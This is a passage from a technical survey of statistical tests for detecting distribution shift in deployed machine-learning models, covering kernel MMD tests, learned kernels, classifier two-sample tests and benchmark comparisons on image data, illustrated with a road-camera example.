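*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that the power of kernel tests falls polynomially with the dimension of the data when the comparison is fair, which roughly means that the total difference between the distributions stays fixed as features are added. The paper traces these tests' reputation for coping well with high-dimensional data to misconceptions. One is confusing the problem of estimating MMD accurately, which may be easy in many dimensions, with that of deciding whether it is zero, which is hard. Another comes from test cases in which every added feature also shifts, so the total difference grows with the dimension and the test seems to keep its power.

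Suppose, for example, that the features are independent with a standard deviation of one, and the mean of a single feature moves by one. With ten features, the squared distance between two inputs averages 20 if they come from the same distribution and 21 if they come from different ones, with a standard deviation of about 9. With 1,000 features, the averages are 2,000 and 2,001, so the difference is still one, but the standard deviation is about 89, ten times larger.

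The next table gives the resulting power for 100 inputs per sample, α = 0.05 and a total shift of half a standard deviation. The joint test uses the squared distance between the two sample means, which MMD approximately measures when the kernel is wide. The separate tests compare the mean of each feature and apply the Bonferroni correction.

| Features | Joint test | Separate tests, shift in one feature | Separate tests, shift spread evenly |
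|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 66% | 78% | 37% |
| 100 | 22% | 54% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 34% | 5% |

Separate tests on each feature do better when the shift is concentrated in one feature, while the joint test is better when many features each shift slightly. Both lose most of their power at 1,000 features, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

The remedy is to run the test on a shorter representation. Rabanser and colleagues reduced each image to 32 numbers in several ways. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the reference images vary most, and 32 of these captured about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. Random projection is faster and combines the pixel values using random weights. They also tried the compressed codes from trained and untrained autoencoders, and the softmax outputs used in black box shift detection.

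None of these methods uses advance knowledge of where the shift will be. Principal components describe the pixels that vary most, so they may miss a new kind of vehicle if it differs mainly in details that contribute little to the variance. Wei and colleagues note that a Gaussian kernel on pixels works reasonably well for small, aligned images such as handwritten digits, but would need huge samples to detect a change of content in natural photographs.

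MMD² is a sum of squared differences along many directions, and a sample of limited size estimates only the leading directions well. The test in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (Cui, Li and Song, 2025) therefore keeps only those directions. This removes noise, but the test cannot detect a shift confined to the directions it drops.

### Learning the kernel

A Gaussian kernel uses the same width throughout the input space. This fails on Blob, a standard test problem with two features. Both samples consist of nine clusters in a three-by-three grid, but the clusters are round in the first sample and mostly stretched along a diagonal in the second. Each feature has the same distribution in both samples, so KS tests on individual features cannot detect the difference. MMD can in principle, but the spacing of the clusters determines the median distance between points,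 and a kernel with that width blurs the clusters' shapes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a neural network to supply a better kernel:

k_ω(x, x′) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ_ω(x), φ_ω(x′)) + ε] q(x, x′)

The network φ_ω, with weights ω, turns each input into features, and κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features. A second Gaussian kernel, q, acts on the raw inputs and prevents the network from treating very distant inputs as similar. The constant ε, between zero and one, ensures that the test can still detect any difference, given enough data, even if training goes badly.

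To choose ω, they maximise an estimate of

J = MMD²/σ_H

where σ_H measures how much the MMD² estimate varies from sample to sample when the distributions differ. In large samples, power depends mainly on √n · J, so doubling J helps as much as quadrupling the amount of data. Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake, because multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 without making the samples any easier to distinguish.

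The procedure uses separate data for learning and testing:

1. Split the reference data and the window at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Adjust ω on the training parts to maximise the estimate of J.
3. Freeze the kernel, compute MMD² on the test parts, and run a permutation test.

Without the split, the network would fit chance differences between the two samples, and the test would count them as evidence of shift. A permutation test could correct for this only by retraining the network for every random division.

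Liu and colleagues compared the deep kernel with a Gaussian kernel whose width they also chose to maximise J:

| Samples compared | Inputs per sample | Power, Gaussian kernel | Power, deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and computer-generated digits | 200 | 19% | 56% |
| Real and computer-generated digits | 400 | 36% | 99.6% |
| Particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 5,000 | 66% | 70% |
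| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 32% | 74% |

The gain was large for images and small for the collisions, which have only four features. The last row may help explain why classifiers are less accurate on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10. The makers of CIFAR-10.1 trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of images and found no significant difference. The deep kernel gives strong evidence that the images differ, but doesn't prove that the difference caused the loss of accuracy.

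Test power depended on the training objective as well as the network. Averaged over four benchmarks, deep kernels had a power of 76% when trained to maximise J, 65% when trained to maximise MMD², and 60% when the network was trained as an ordinary classifier.

For a monitor, the main drawback is that training the kernel uses up deployment data that could have gone to the test. A window of 200 images might be split into 100 for training and 100 for the test. Two newer methods, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, avoid this split by combining Gaussian-type kernels of many widths and adjusting the threshold for the number of kernels tried. They use every input in the test but cannot learn features.

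### Tests built from generative models

Two tests from 2026 borrow an idea from image generators that learn to move points gradually from one distribution to another. If a reference input X and a deployment input X′ are drawn at random from the same distribution, any two values are equally likely to occur in either order. Swapping them reverses the difference X′ − X but leaves the midpoint (X + X′)/2 unchanged, so the difference averages zero among all pairs with the same midpoint.

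In the road camera example, suppose a dim image has the value 1 and any other image 0, and the share of dim images rises from 20% in the reference data to 60% in deployment. The midpoint between a reference image and a deployment image is 0.5 when exactly one of them is dim. That is the deployment image with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the reference image with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The average difference at this midpoint, deployment minus reference, is therefore (0.48 − 0.08)/0.56 = 0.71, whereas it would be zero without a shift.

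Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, extend this from midpoints to blends in other proportions. They train a network on half of the data to predict X′ − X from a blend of the two inputs. On the other half, they multiply the network's prediction by the actual difference and average the results. Without a shift, each product is as likely to be positive as negative, so flipping the signs at random shows how large the average could be by chance, without rerunning the network. A variant trains the network to maximise a signal-to-noise ratio, much as Liu and colleagues maximise J.

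On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the two variants detected the difference in 99.8% and 99.5% of trials. MMD-FUSE reached 94%, MMDAgg 86% and the deep kernel 83%. Wang and colleagues resized the images, which may explain why the deep kernel did better than its 74% in the original study.

Images from modern generators were harder to detect. With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated CIFAR-10 images, the signal-to-noise variant detected the output of a diffusion model called ScoreSDE in 32% of trials, compared with 17% for MMD-FUSE. MMD-FUSE did better on another generator, MeanFlow, with a detection rate of 79% compared with 60%. So neither test is best for every shift, and the zero-flow test still uses half of its data for training.

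English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, use a related symmetry without training anything. They form one set of blends that lie closer to the reference inputs and a mirror-image set that lie closer to the deployment inputs, and add random noise to both. In the simplest version, with t below one half and noise z scaled by γ, the two sets are

(1 − t)X + tX′ + γz and tX + (1 − t)X′ + γz

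If nothing has shifted, both sets have the same distribution. The test measures the difference between them over all pairs of inputs, repeats this for several noise levels and types of blend, and combines the results in a permutation test on the full sample.

The table shows its power on Blob with 270 points per sample and on handwritten digits with 200 per sample, where the second sample lacked some of the digits.

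| Test | Blob | 4, 6 and 8 missing | 6 and 8 missing | 8 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative process | 93% | 77% | 41% | 12% |
| MMD-FUSE | 76% | 62% | 31% | 10% |
| MMDAgg | 77% | 59% | 25% | 9% |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of median width | 7% | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The 5% in the bottom row is the same as the false alarm rate, so a monitor that runs MMD on raw inputs with the default kernel width may detect almost no shifts.

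The last column shows how much the representation matters. English and colleagues reduced each digit to 49 brightness values and used no learned features, and even the best test detected the missing eights in only 12% of trials. With an accurate digit classifier, the chi-squared test on predicted classes would detect them in more than 90% of such samples, because the count of eights would fall from about 20 to zero. The new test also takes a lot of computation, because it estimates the difference between the two sets by random sampling. English and colleagues leave high-dimensional data to future work.

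### When every difference is significant

Two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so trivial alarms in very large windows become more common as tests become more powerful. With ten features and a million images per sample, the KS threshold is 0.0024, and a shift in average brightness of 0.6% of a standard deviation reaches it.

Capping the sample size, as one of DataEval's detectors does, hides small differences by making the test less precise. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, instead change the null hypothesis to state that the distance between the distributions is at most a tolerance ε. This approach, called closeness testing, raises an alarm only when the data show that the distance is larger.

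Suppose the operator accepts a rise of up to 0.1 standard deviations in average brightness. At α = 0.05, the ordinary test raises an alarm when the observed rise exceeds 1.645 × √(2/n) standard deviations, and the closeness test adds 0.1 to that threshold.

| Images per sample | Rise needed, ordinary test | Rise needed, tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.123 |
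| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

More data bring the ordinary threshold down to zero but the closeness threshold only down to the tolerance.

For images, Zhou and colleagues measure distance with a rescaled form of MMD. They found that pairs of distributions with the same MMD can differ in how easily a sample of fixed size tells them apart, and that tightly concentrated distributions are easier. For a Gaussian kernel, whose largest value is one, their measure is

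NAMMD = MMD²/(4 − s_p − s_q)

where s_p and s_q are the average similarities within each distribution. In the example with eight images, NAMMD is 0.732/(4 − 0.454 − 0.454) = 0.24. If both samples were tighter, with average similarities of 0.9 within them and 0.534 across them, MMD² would still be 0.732, but NAMMD would rise to 0.33.

Zhou and colleagues set the threshold using a normal approximation for NAMMD at the edge of the tolerance, which requires reasonably large samples of independent inputs. A permutation test cannot set it because the new null hypothesis allows the distributions to differ slightly, so the sample labels are no longer interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues prove that their test has more power than one based on plain MMD when the distributions meet a condition on their average similarities.

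Choosing ε is the hard part, because few operators know what a NAMMD of 0.24 means for their model. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting ε to the distance between a known pair of datasets. For the road camera, the operator could measure the distance between two ordinary weeks in which the classifier worked well, then test whether the current week is further away than that. This bases ε on experience, but two shifts of equal distance can still affect accuracy very differently.

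Zhou and colleagues suggest reading the lack of an alarm as "within tolerance", but a small window of data doesn't justify that conclusion. If the true average brightness has risen by 0.2 standard deviations, twice the tolerance, the closeness test with 100 images per sample raises an alarm only 17% of the time. An equivalence test with the same tolerance would need more than 540 images per sample to give positive evidence of stability, even if the two observed averages were equal.

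## Training a classifier to tell reference data from deployment data

The operator trains a domain classifier to guess whether an input came from the reference data or from the deployment window. If both samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat chance on new examples, so accuracy above chance is evidence of a shift. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) traces the idea of using a classifier to compare two samples to a 2003 paper by Friedman, and sets out the version that most later work builds on.

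### The test in five steps

Suppose the operator of the road camera has 500 reference images and a window of 500 new ones.

1. **Label each image by its origin.** Reference images get the label 0 and deployment images the label 1. The test does not use the vehicle labels.
2. **Shuffle and split.** The operator mixes the 1,000 images and divides them at random, for example into 600 for training and 400 for testing.
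3. **Train a classifier** to predict the origin of the 600 training images.
4. **Measure its accuracy** on the 400 held-out images. Accuracy on the training images would prove nothing, because a flexible network can memorise where each one came from.
5. **Compare the accuracy with chance.** If nothing has shifted, each held-out guess is right with probability 1/2, and the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution.

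If the classifier labels 220 of the 400 images correctly, its accuracy is 55%. Random guessing would get 220 or more right 2.6% of the time, so the detector raises an alarm at α = 0.05. The operator could also use a permutation test, which does not require retraining the classifier.

Chance accuracy is 50% only when the two samples are the same size. With 9,000 reference images and 1,000 new ones, a classifier that labels every image "reference" is right 90% of the time. The operator can keep the baseline at 50% by drawing equal numbers from each sample, or by measuring accuracy on each sample separately and averaging the two figures.

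Accuracy is easier to interpret than most test statistics. With samples of equal size, the best possible domain classifier has an accuracy of (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the total variation distance between the distributions. A true accuracy of 55% therefore means δ is at least 0.10. δ may be larger, since a better classifier might find more differences.

### Power

Let 1/2 + ε be the classifier's expected accuracy, n the number of held-out inputs and Φ the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the test's power is approximately

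Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

At α = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is 1.645. For a classifier that is right 55% of the time and is tested on 100 held-out inputs, the expression in the outer brackets is (0.05 × 10 − 0.822)/0.497 = −0.65, which gives a power of 0.26. The table shows the power for other cases.

| Held-out inputs | Accuracy needed for an alarm | Power if true accuracy is 52.5% | 55% | 60% |
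|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 54.1% | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 0.47 | 0.94 | >0.99 |

If the only change were a rise in dim images from 20% to 25%, the best possible classifier would be 52.5% accurate. Counting dim images detected that rise about 98% of the time in a window of 1,000. That calculation treated the reference share as exact and used every image in the window, whereas only half of the classifier's 1,000 held-out images come from deployment. Counting also required the operator to know to watch brightness.

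### How much data to train on

More training data usually makes the classifier more accurate, but leaves fewer inputs for the test. Suppose an operator has 400 inputs in total, and that accuracy rises with the size of the training set as follows:

| Training inputs | Held-out inputs | Accuracy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 55% | 0.41 |
| 300 | 100 | 58% | 0.48 |
| 360 | 40 | 59% | 0.30 |

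The best split depends on the shift. A simple classifier can learn an obvious change from a few dozen examples, while a subtle change may take a flexible network and thousands of examples. The operator does not know which to expect, and most studies split the data in half. For the deep kernels described earlier, Liu and colleagues derive a bound on power that is highest when the number of training inputs grows in proportion to (N√log N)^(3/4), where N is the total. This grows more slowly than N, so the share used for training should shrink as the data increase.

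Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) recover some of the information lost in the split in *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing*. They first train an autoencoder on all the inputs, including those held out for the test. The autoencoder is trained without the labels showing which sample each input came from, so a permutation test still keeps its false alarm rate. They then train the domain classifier on the autoencoder's features, using only the training half. On simulated data, handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, this method had more power than established tests.

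### The original experiments

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. Larger networks did not perform significantly better. When both samples came from the same Gaussian distribution, the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, apart from random variation, for samples of 25 to 10,000 points.

They then compared a Gaussian distribution with Student's t distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. They rescaled both to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so a test had to detect the difference in shape. The Kuiper test, a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that works only on single features, had the most power, and the neural network had almost as much. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test did worst because it compares average ranks, which are the same for both distributions.

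In a harder experiment, the tests had to distinguish research papers from different fields at NIPS, a machine learning conference. The first row of the table gives the false alarm rate for two samples from the same field, and the other rows give the power for five pairs of fields. "Mean embedding" is a kernel test that compares the samples at a few chosen locations.

| Fields compared | Neural network | MMD | Mean embedding |
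|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference with itself | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Bayesian inference and deep learning | 1.00 | 0.906 | 0.954 |
| Bayesian inference and learning theory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.990 |
| Bayesian inference and neuroscience | 1.00 | 0.952 | 1.00 |
| Learning theory and deep learning | 1.00 | 0.876 | 0.956 |
| Learning theory and neuroscience | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.960 |

The neural network matched or beat both kernel tests on every pair, with fewer false alarms. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, it reached a power of 0.997, while two kernel tests reached 1.00. The differences within these pairs were large enough for several tests to detect almost every time, so the experiments are of little use for comparing the methods on subtle shifts.

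*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, 2016) studied the use of a linear classifier's accuracy to test whether two Gaussian distributions with the same known covariance have different means. The test's power improved at the best possible rate, but the test may lose a small constant factor compared with testing the means directly.

### Using the classifier's confidence

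Accuracy counts a confident correct prediction the same as a lucky guess, which matters most when a shift affects few inputs. Suppose a cracked lens spoils 10 of the 200 held-out deployment images and none of the 200 reference images. The domain classifier recognises the spoiled images with 95% confidence but can only guess for the rest. It gets about 205 of the 400 right, and random guessing would do at least that well a third of the time.

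Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, use the logit instead, which is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier assigns to one of the two origins. Their statistic is the difference between the average logits of the two samples:

T = (average of f(x) over held-out deployment inputs) − (average of f(x) over held-out reference inputs)

In the example, each spoiled image has a logit of about 3. If each of the other logits is randomly 0.1 or −0.1, T is about 0.15. A random relabelling of the held-out images produces a value that large only when it assigns all ten spoiled images to the deployment sample, which happens about once in 1,100 attempts, so the p-value is about 0.001 instead of 0.33. The permutation test also takes little compute, because it only reshuffles logits the classifier has already computed.

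Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, explain why confidence carries so much information. If the samples are equally large and P(x) is the true probability that x comes from deployment, Bayes' rule gives

P(x)/(1 − P(x)) = q(x)/p(x)

The right side is the likelihood ratio, which the most powerful test would use if both distributions were known. A classifier that estimates P(x) well therefore approximates this test without estimating either density. The proof requires the estimates to approach the true probabilities uniformly over all inputs, a condition that Cai and colleagues call "somewhat strong and artificial".

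Cai and colleagues ran simulations with 100 inputs per sample and 100 features, where either one feature shifted a lot or all of them shifted slightly. With the same classifier, a test based on predicted probabilities always had more power than one based on accuracy. A random forest reached the theoretical limit for the concentrated shift, and a support vector machine came close to it for the spread-out shift. Cai and colleagues report that they could always find a classifier with which their test beat the others. An operator who tries several classifiers and reports only the lowest p-value will raise too many false alarms, so the operator has to choose the classifier using the training data alone.

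Logits do not always win. Liu and colleagues measured the power of both versions on real data:

| Samples compared | Inputs per sample | Accuracy | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and computer-generated digits | 200 | 19% | 23% |
| Real and computer-generated digits | 400 | 65% | 71% |
| Particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 3,000 | 26% | 40% |
| Particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 5,000 | 59% | 45% |
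| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 45% | 53% |

### How classifier tests relate to kernel tests

The deep kernel had at least as much power as both classifier tests in every row of that table. Liu and colleagues explain the gap by showing that a classifier test is nearly a special case of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let f(x) be the classifier's logit, and define a kernel that equals 1/4 when the classifier assigns both inputs to the same chosen sample and zero otherwise:

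k(x, x′) = ¼ · 1[f(x) > 0] · 1[f(x′) > 0]

With this kernel, the MMD is half the absolute difference between the fractions of the two samples where f is positive, which equals |accuracy − 1/2|. In the road camera example, suppose the share of dim images rises from 20% in the reference data to 60% in deployment, and the classifier assigns the dim images, and no others, to deployment. The MMD is then ½ × 0.40 = 0.20, and the accuracy is 70%. The logit test corresponds to the kernel f(x)f(x′), whose MMD is the absolute difference between the two samples' average logits.

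Both kernels reduce each input to a single score, which the classifier learned from the training half. A deep kernel instead learns a set of features from the same half and compares the test samples on all of them, so it can detect differences that no single learned score captures.

Training a classifier in the usual way also reduces the test's power. On the four benchmarks where the deep kernel averaged 76% power, the test based on classifier accuracy averaged 55% and the test based on logits averaged 66%. The logit test's average rose to 70% when Liu and colleagues trained the logit function to maximise estimated power.

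Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, dispute the need for a special training objective. Like Cheng and Cloninger, they compare the average output of a learned function h on the two samples. Power then depends on a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the difference in averages divided by a measure of its random variation. They prove that if h has the scale and offset that minimise its squared loss L, then

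L = c(1 − c)/(1 + SNR²)

where c is the share of inputs that come from the first sample. The function with the lowest squared loss therefore has the highest power, and when the samples are equally large the same is true of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For unequal samples, the loss must give more weight to inputs from the smaller one.

With samples of equal size, a function that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. If training lowers the loss on new data to 0.24, the SNR is 0.20 and a test on 100 held-out inputs has a power of about 65%. An operator can run this calculation on a validation set taken from the training half to judge whether the window is large enough.

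The theorem describes the best possible function, and a network trained on a few hundred images may be far from it, so the theorem is compatible with the advantage that Liu and colleagues measured. The theorem's practical benefit is that operators can use standard software. Kübler and colleagues used AutoGluon, a program that tries many types of model and combines the best, and obtained competitive results on images and tables with the same settings throughout.

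### Finding out what has changed

A domain classifier also gives evidence of what has changed. The operator can start with the deployment inputs that the classifier identifies most confidently, since these are the least like the reference data. In the cracked lens example, the ten spoiled images would come first. The reference inputs that the classifier identifies most confidently show what has become rarer. When Kübler and colleagues removed the zeros from one of two samples of handwritten digits, they could see the difference in the images with the highest and lowest scores.

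The classifier's features can also help show how the two datasets differ. In the experiment with facial expressions, Lopez-Paz and Oquab subtracted the network's weights for negative faces from those for positive ones, and found that the eyebrows, smile lines and lips differed most. For the research papers, the strongest features for Bayesian inference were word stems such as "infer" and "markov", while those for learning theory included "inequ" and "norm". With tables of measurements, a random forest can rank the columns by importance, but the ranking can be incomplete because the classifier may use only one of two columns that carry the same information.

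An operator who knows which features changed may still not know why. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs. If a clinic's domain classifier relies almost entirely on patients' weight, the clinic may have begun to see heavier patients, or one of its systems may have switched from kilograms to pounds. The operator can use the ranking of features to decide where to look, and plotting the values or checking a few records would usually show which explanation is right.

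### Weaknesses in deployment

The first drawback is the number of deployment inputs the method needs. Suppose an operator trains the classifier on half of a window of 64 deployment images and tests it on the other half, together with 32 reference images. To raise an alarm, the classifier must get 40 of the 64 held-out images right (62.5%) after training on just 32 deployment images.

Other tests can work with windows this small. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and monitored them on another, where the accuracy of one network fell from 98% to 84%. They did not try a domain classifier, but of the tests they ran on that network's features, a Cramér–von Mises test, which resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, had a consistently high detection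 rate even with windows of 16 images. Most of the other tests needed larger windows. Larger windows generally raised the detection rate, but a drone would need more time to fill them and to run the computation.

A domain classifier must also be retrained for each window, because it learns the difference between two particular samples. Training is usually the slowest part of the test, although AutoGluon can build a strong model from a large table in under a minute. An operator could instead apply last week's classifier to this week's window and use all the new inputs for testing. The false alarm rate remains valid if the reference inputs in the test were also not used to train the classifier. But last week's classifier will mainly detect shifts that resemble last week's.

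The classifier may also rely on trivial cues. If the inputs include timestamps, it can be right every time just by learning that deployment inputs are later than reference inputs. A change of file format can have a similar effect, since JPEG compression, for example, leaves traces in an image's pixels. Lopez-Paz and Oquab encountered this problem when they used the test to judge computer-generated images. Classifiers working from pixels could tell even realistic-looking generated images from real ones almost perfectly, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns.

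They solved it by running the test on features from a network trained on natural photographs, which made the results depend more on what the images looked like. An operator can do the same with the deployed model's own features, and should remove timestamps and convert all files to one format first. However, converting the files can hide a change in compression, which can also lower a model's accuracy. If the deployed model receives compressed images, the test should too.

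Near-identical frames from the road camera are a bigger problem here than for other tests, because a random split puts some of them in the training half and others in the test half. The classifier can then memorise a particular lorry from the deployment window and recognise it in the held-out frames, even if the traffic has not changed. Splitting the data into separate blocks of time prevents this leak. The operator should also thin out the frames, because the binomial test assumes independent inputs.

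### Finding shifted inputs in a mixed window

Many windows contain a mixture of normal and shifted inputs. If fog affects only 10% of the road camera's images, even the best possible domain classifier is right just 55% of the time, because it can't distinguish the other 90% from reference images. Its training labels are also misleading, since they mark every clear image in the window as "deployment".

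Positive-unlabelled learning is designed for such mixtures. It starts from a set of inputs known to be normal, called positive, and an unlabelled pool that contains both kinds. The aim is to score each input by whether it has shifted, whereas a classifier two-sample test gives one verdict on the whole window. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies this approach to covariate shift with a method called S-PUNA:

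1. Turn each image into features, using an intermediate layer of a pretrained network.
2. Label the pool images closest to the known normal images as normal, and the most distant ones as shifted.
3. For each remaining image, compare its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the normal set and in the shifted set. Add the clearest cases to each set, and repeat.
4. Stop when the spectral entropy of the shifted set begins to fall. This number measures how evenly the set's features vary across different directions.
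5. Train a small classifier on the resulting labels.

The stopping rule relies on entropy falling when normal images start to contaminate the shifted set. This does not always happen, although the paper offers a general proof. If the shifted images vary mainly in one direction and normal images differ from them in another, contamination spreads the variation more evenly and raises the entropy.

S-PUNA separated normal from adverse driving scenes with an AUROC of 0.828, using DINOv2 features. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, it averaged 0.982, compared with 0.906 for the best earlier positive-unlabelled method and 0.986 for a classifier trained with correct labels. Half of the images in these pools were shifted. When only 5% were, S-PUNA's average fell to 0.916 and the earlier method's fell to 0.710.

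The AUROC figures measure how well S-PUNA ranks images when a shift has occurred, not how often it would raise a false alarm when none has. The second step always labels some images as shifted, even if the whole pool is normal, so an operator would need to run a two-sample test first, then use S-PUNA to find the images responsible.

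## How the methods compare in experiments

Many later comparisons of shift detectors build on the one that Rabanser and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2019. In that comparison, tests on a classifier's softmax outputs ranked first, and the domain classifier did badly when there were few images. Studies of tabular data, aerial photographs and medical scans have since confirmed parts of this ranking and contradicted others, often because they counted the data differently or tested other representations.

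### The 2019 benchmark

The benchmark used MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. For each collection, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier, kept 10,000 images as reference data and altered another 10,000 to serve as deployment data. They simulated ten kinds of shift:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 (three kinds)
- rotation, displacement and zoom in three strengths (three kinds)
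- adversarial changes, which are slight alterations calculated to make a classifier err
- removal of images from one class
- removal of images from one class, with medium rotation, displacement and zoom in half of the images
- removal of every class but one, with medium rotation, displacement and zoom

They set the share of affected images (or the share removed from the class) to 10%, 50% or 100%. Each detector received from 10 to 10,000 deployment images, except the kernel tests (MMD), which received at most 1,000. Each test used α = 0.05 and was repeated on five random splits of the data. Two datasets, three shares and five splits make 30 trials for each kind of shift at each sample size, and 300 for all ten kinds. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each detector raised an alarm.

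| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS), softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS, codes from an untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| KS, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared, predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD, codes from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
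| MMD, softmax outputs | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| MMD, raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |

With 20 or more images, the KS test on softmax outputs had the highest detection rate at every sample size. Using the codes of an untrained autoencoder, which has random weights, also worked well with 10,000 images. At that size, the softmax method's lead over it had shrunk to two percentage points, or about six of the 300 trials.

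Rabanser and colleagues found no general advantage in testing all features jointly, which surprised them because the Bonferroni correction makes separate tests so strict. MMD and the separate KS tests performed about equally on raw pixels with 1,000 images, but the KS tests were 20 points better on softmax outputs.

The domain classifier's detection rate is only 1% with 10 images because it needs some of them for training. If it trains on five and is tested on the other five plus five reference images, it must classify at least nine of those ten correctly to raise an alarm.

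The overall percentages average over very different shifts. The next table gives the results of the KS test on softmax outputs for each kind.

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, small | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise, medium | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Noise, large | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Rotation, displacement and zoom, small | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Rotation, displacement and zoom, medium | 67% | 90% | 100% |
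| Rotation, displacement and zoom, large | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Images of one class removed, plus medium image changes | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| One class only, plus medium image changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For small noise, a detection rate of 10% means three alarms in 30 trials, hardly more than false alarms alone would produce. A different mix of shifts would have changed the overall figures, and perhaps the ranking. With 1,000 images, MMD on autoencoder codes detected large noise in every trial, compared with 87% for the softmax test. But it detected only 40% of adversarial shifts, while the softmax test detected 83%, probably because an adversarial change barely alters the pixels and is designed to alter the classifier's output.

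The share of affected images mattered as much as the kind of shift:

| Share affected | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might suit the 10% case better.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested the datasets' original training and test splits, and found an unexpected, significant difference between MNIST's training and test images. Many of the images that the domain classifier identified most confidently were sixes, so they compared the sixes in the two sets pixel by pixel. The smallest p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and better centred. Choosing the digit after looking at the data exaggerates the evidence, but multiplying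 the p-value by ten to account for the ten digits would not change the conclusion. By the study's own check, the difference did not harm the digit classifier's performance. The main experiments avoided the problem by pooling the images and splitting them at random.

### Limits of the benchmark, and a rerun

All ten shifts were simulated on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Adding noise to a photograph changes one thing at a known strength, whereas a new camera may change colour, sharpness and framing together. Rabanser and colleagues also drew the images independently from a fixed collection, and left streams of related images, such as successive frames from a road camera, to future work.

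The main objection in the meta-review of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues was that it did not include a comparison with methods that don't use two-sample tests. The version published at NeurIPS discusses OOD scores but does not test any, so the benchmark cannot show whether a good OOD score, averaged over the window, would have outperformed the softmax test.

Where others have rerun the benchmark's tests, they have found reasonably similar results. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reran KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. Averaged over sample sizes, their detection rates differed from the original ones by three to five percentage points, depending on the method. The two largest gaps, both about 14 points, were for random projections, and the researchers could not fully explain the one at 1,000 images. They did not rerun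 the softmax test or the domain classifier, so the benchmark's best-known results still come only from the original runs.

Unlike the overall table, the rerun reports the two datasets separately. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combined shift in images and class proportions on MNIST, but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. When images were removed from classes, MMD raised an alarm in 60% of trials on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. Shifts are evidently much easier to detect in digits on a plain background than in photographs, so an operator monitoring photographs should expect detection rates below the averages above.

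### Combined detectors on tables of data

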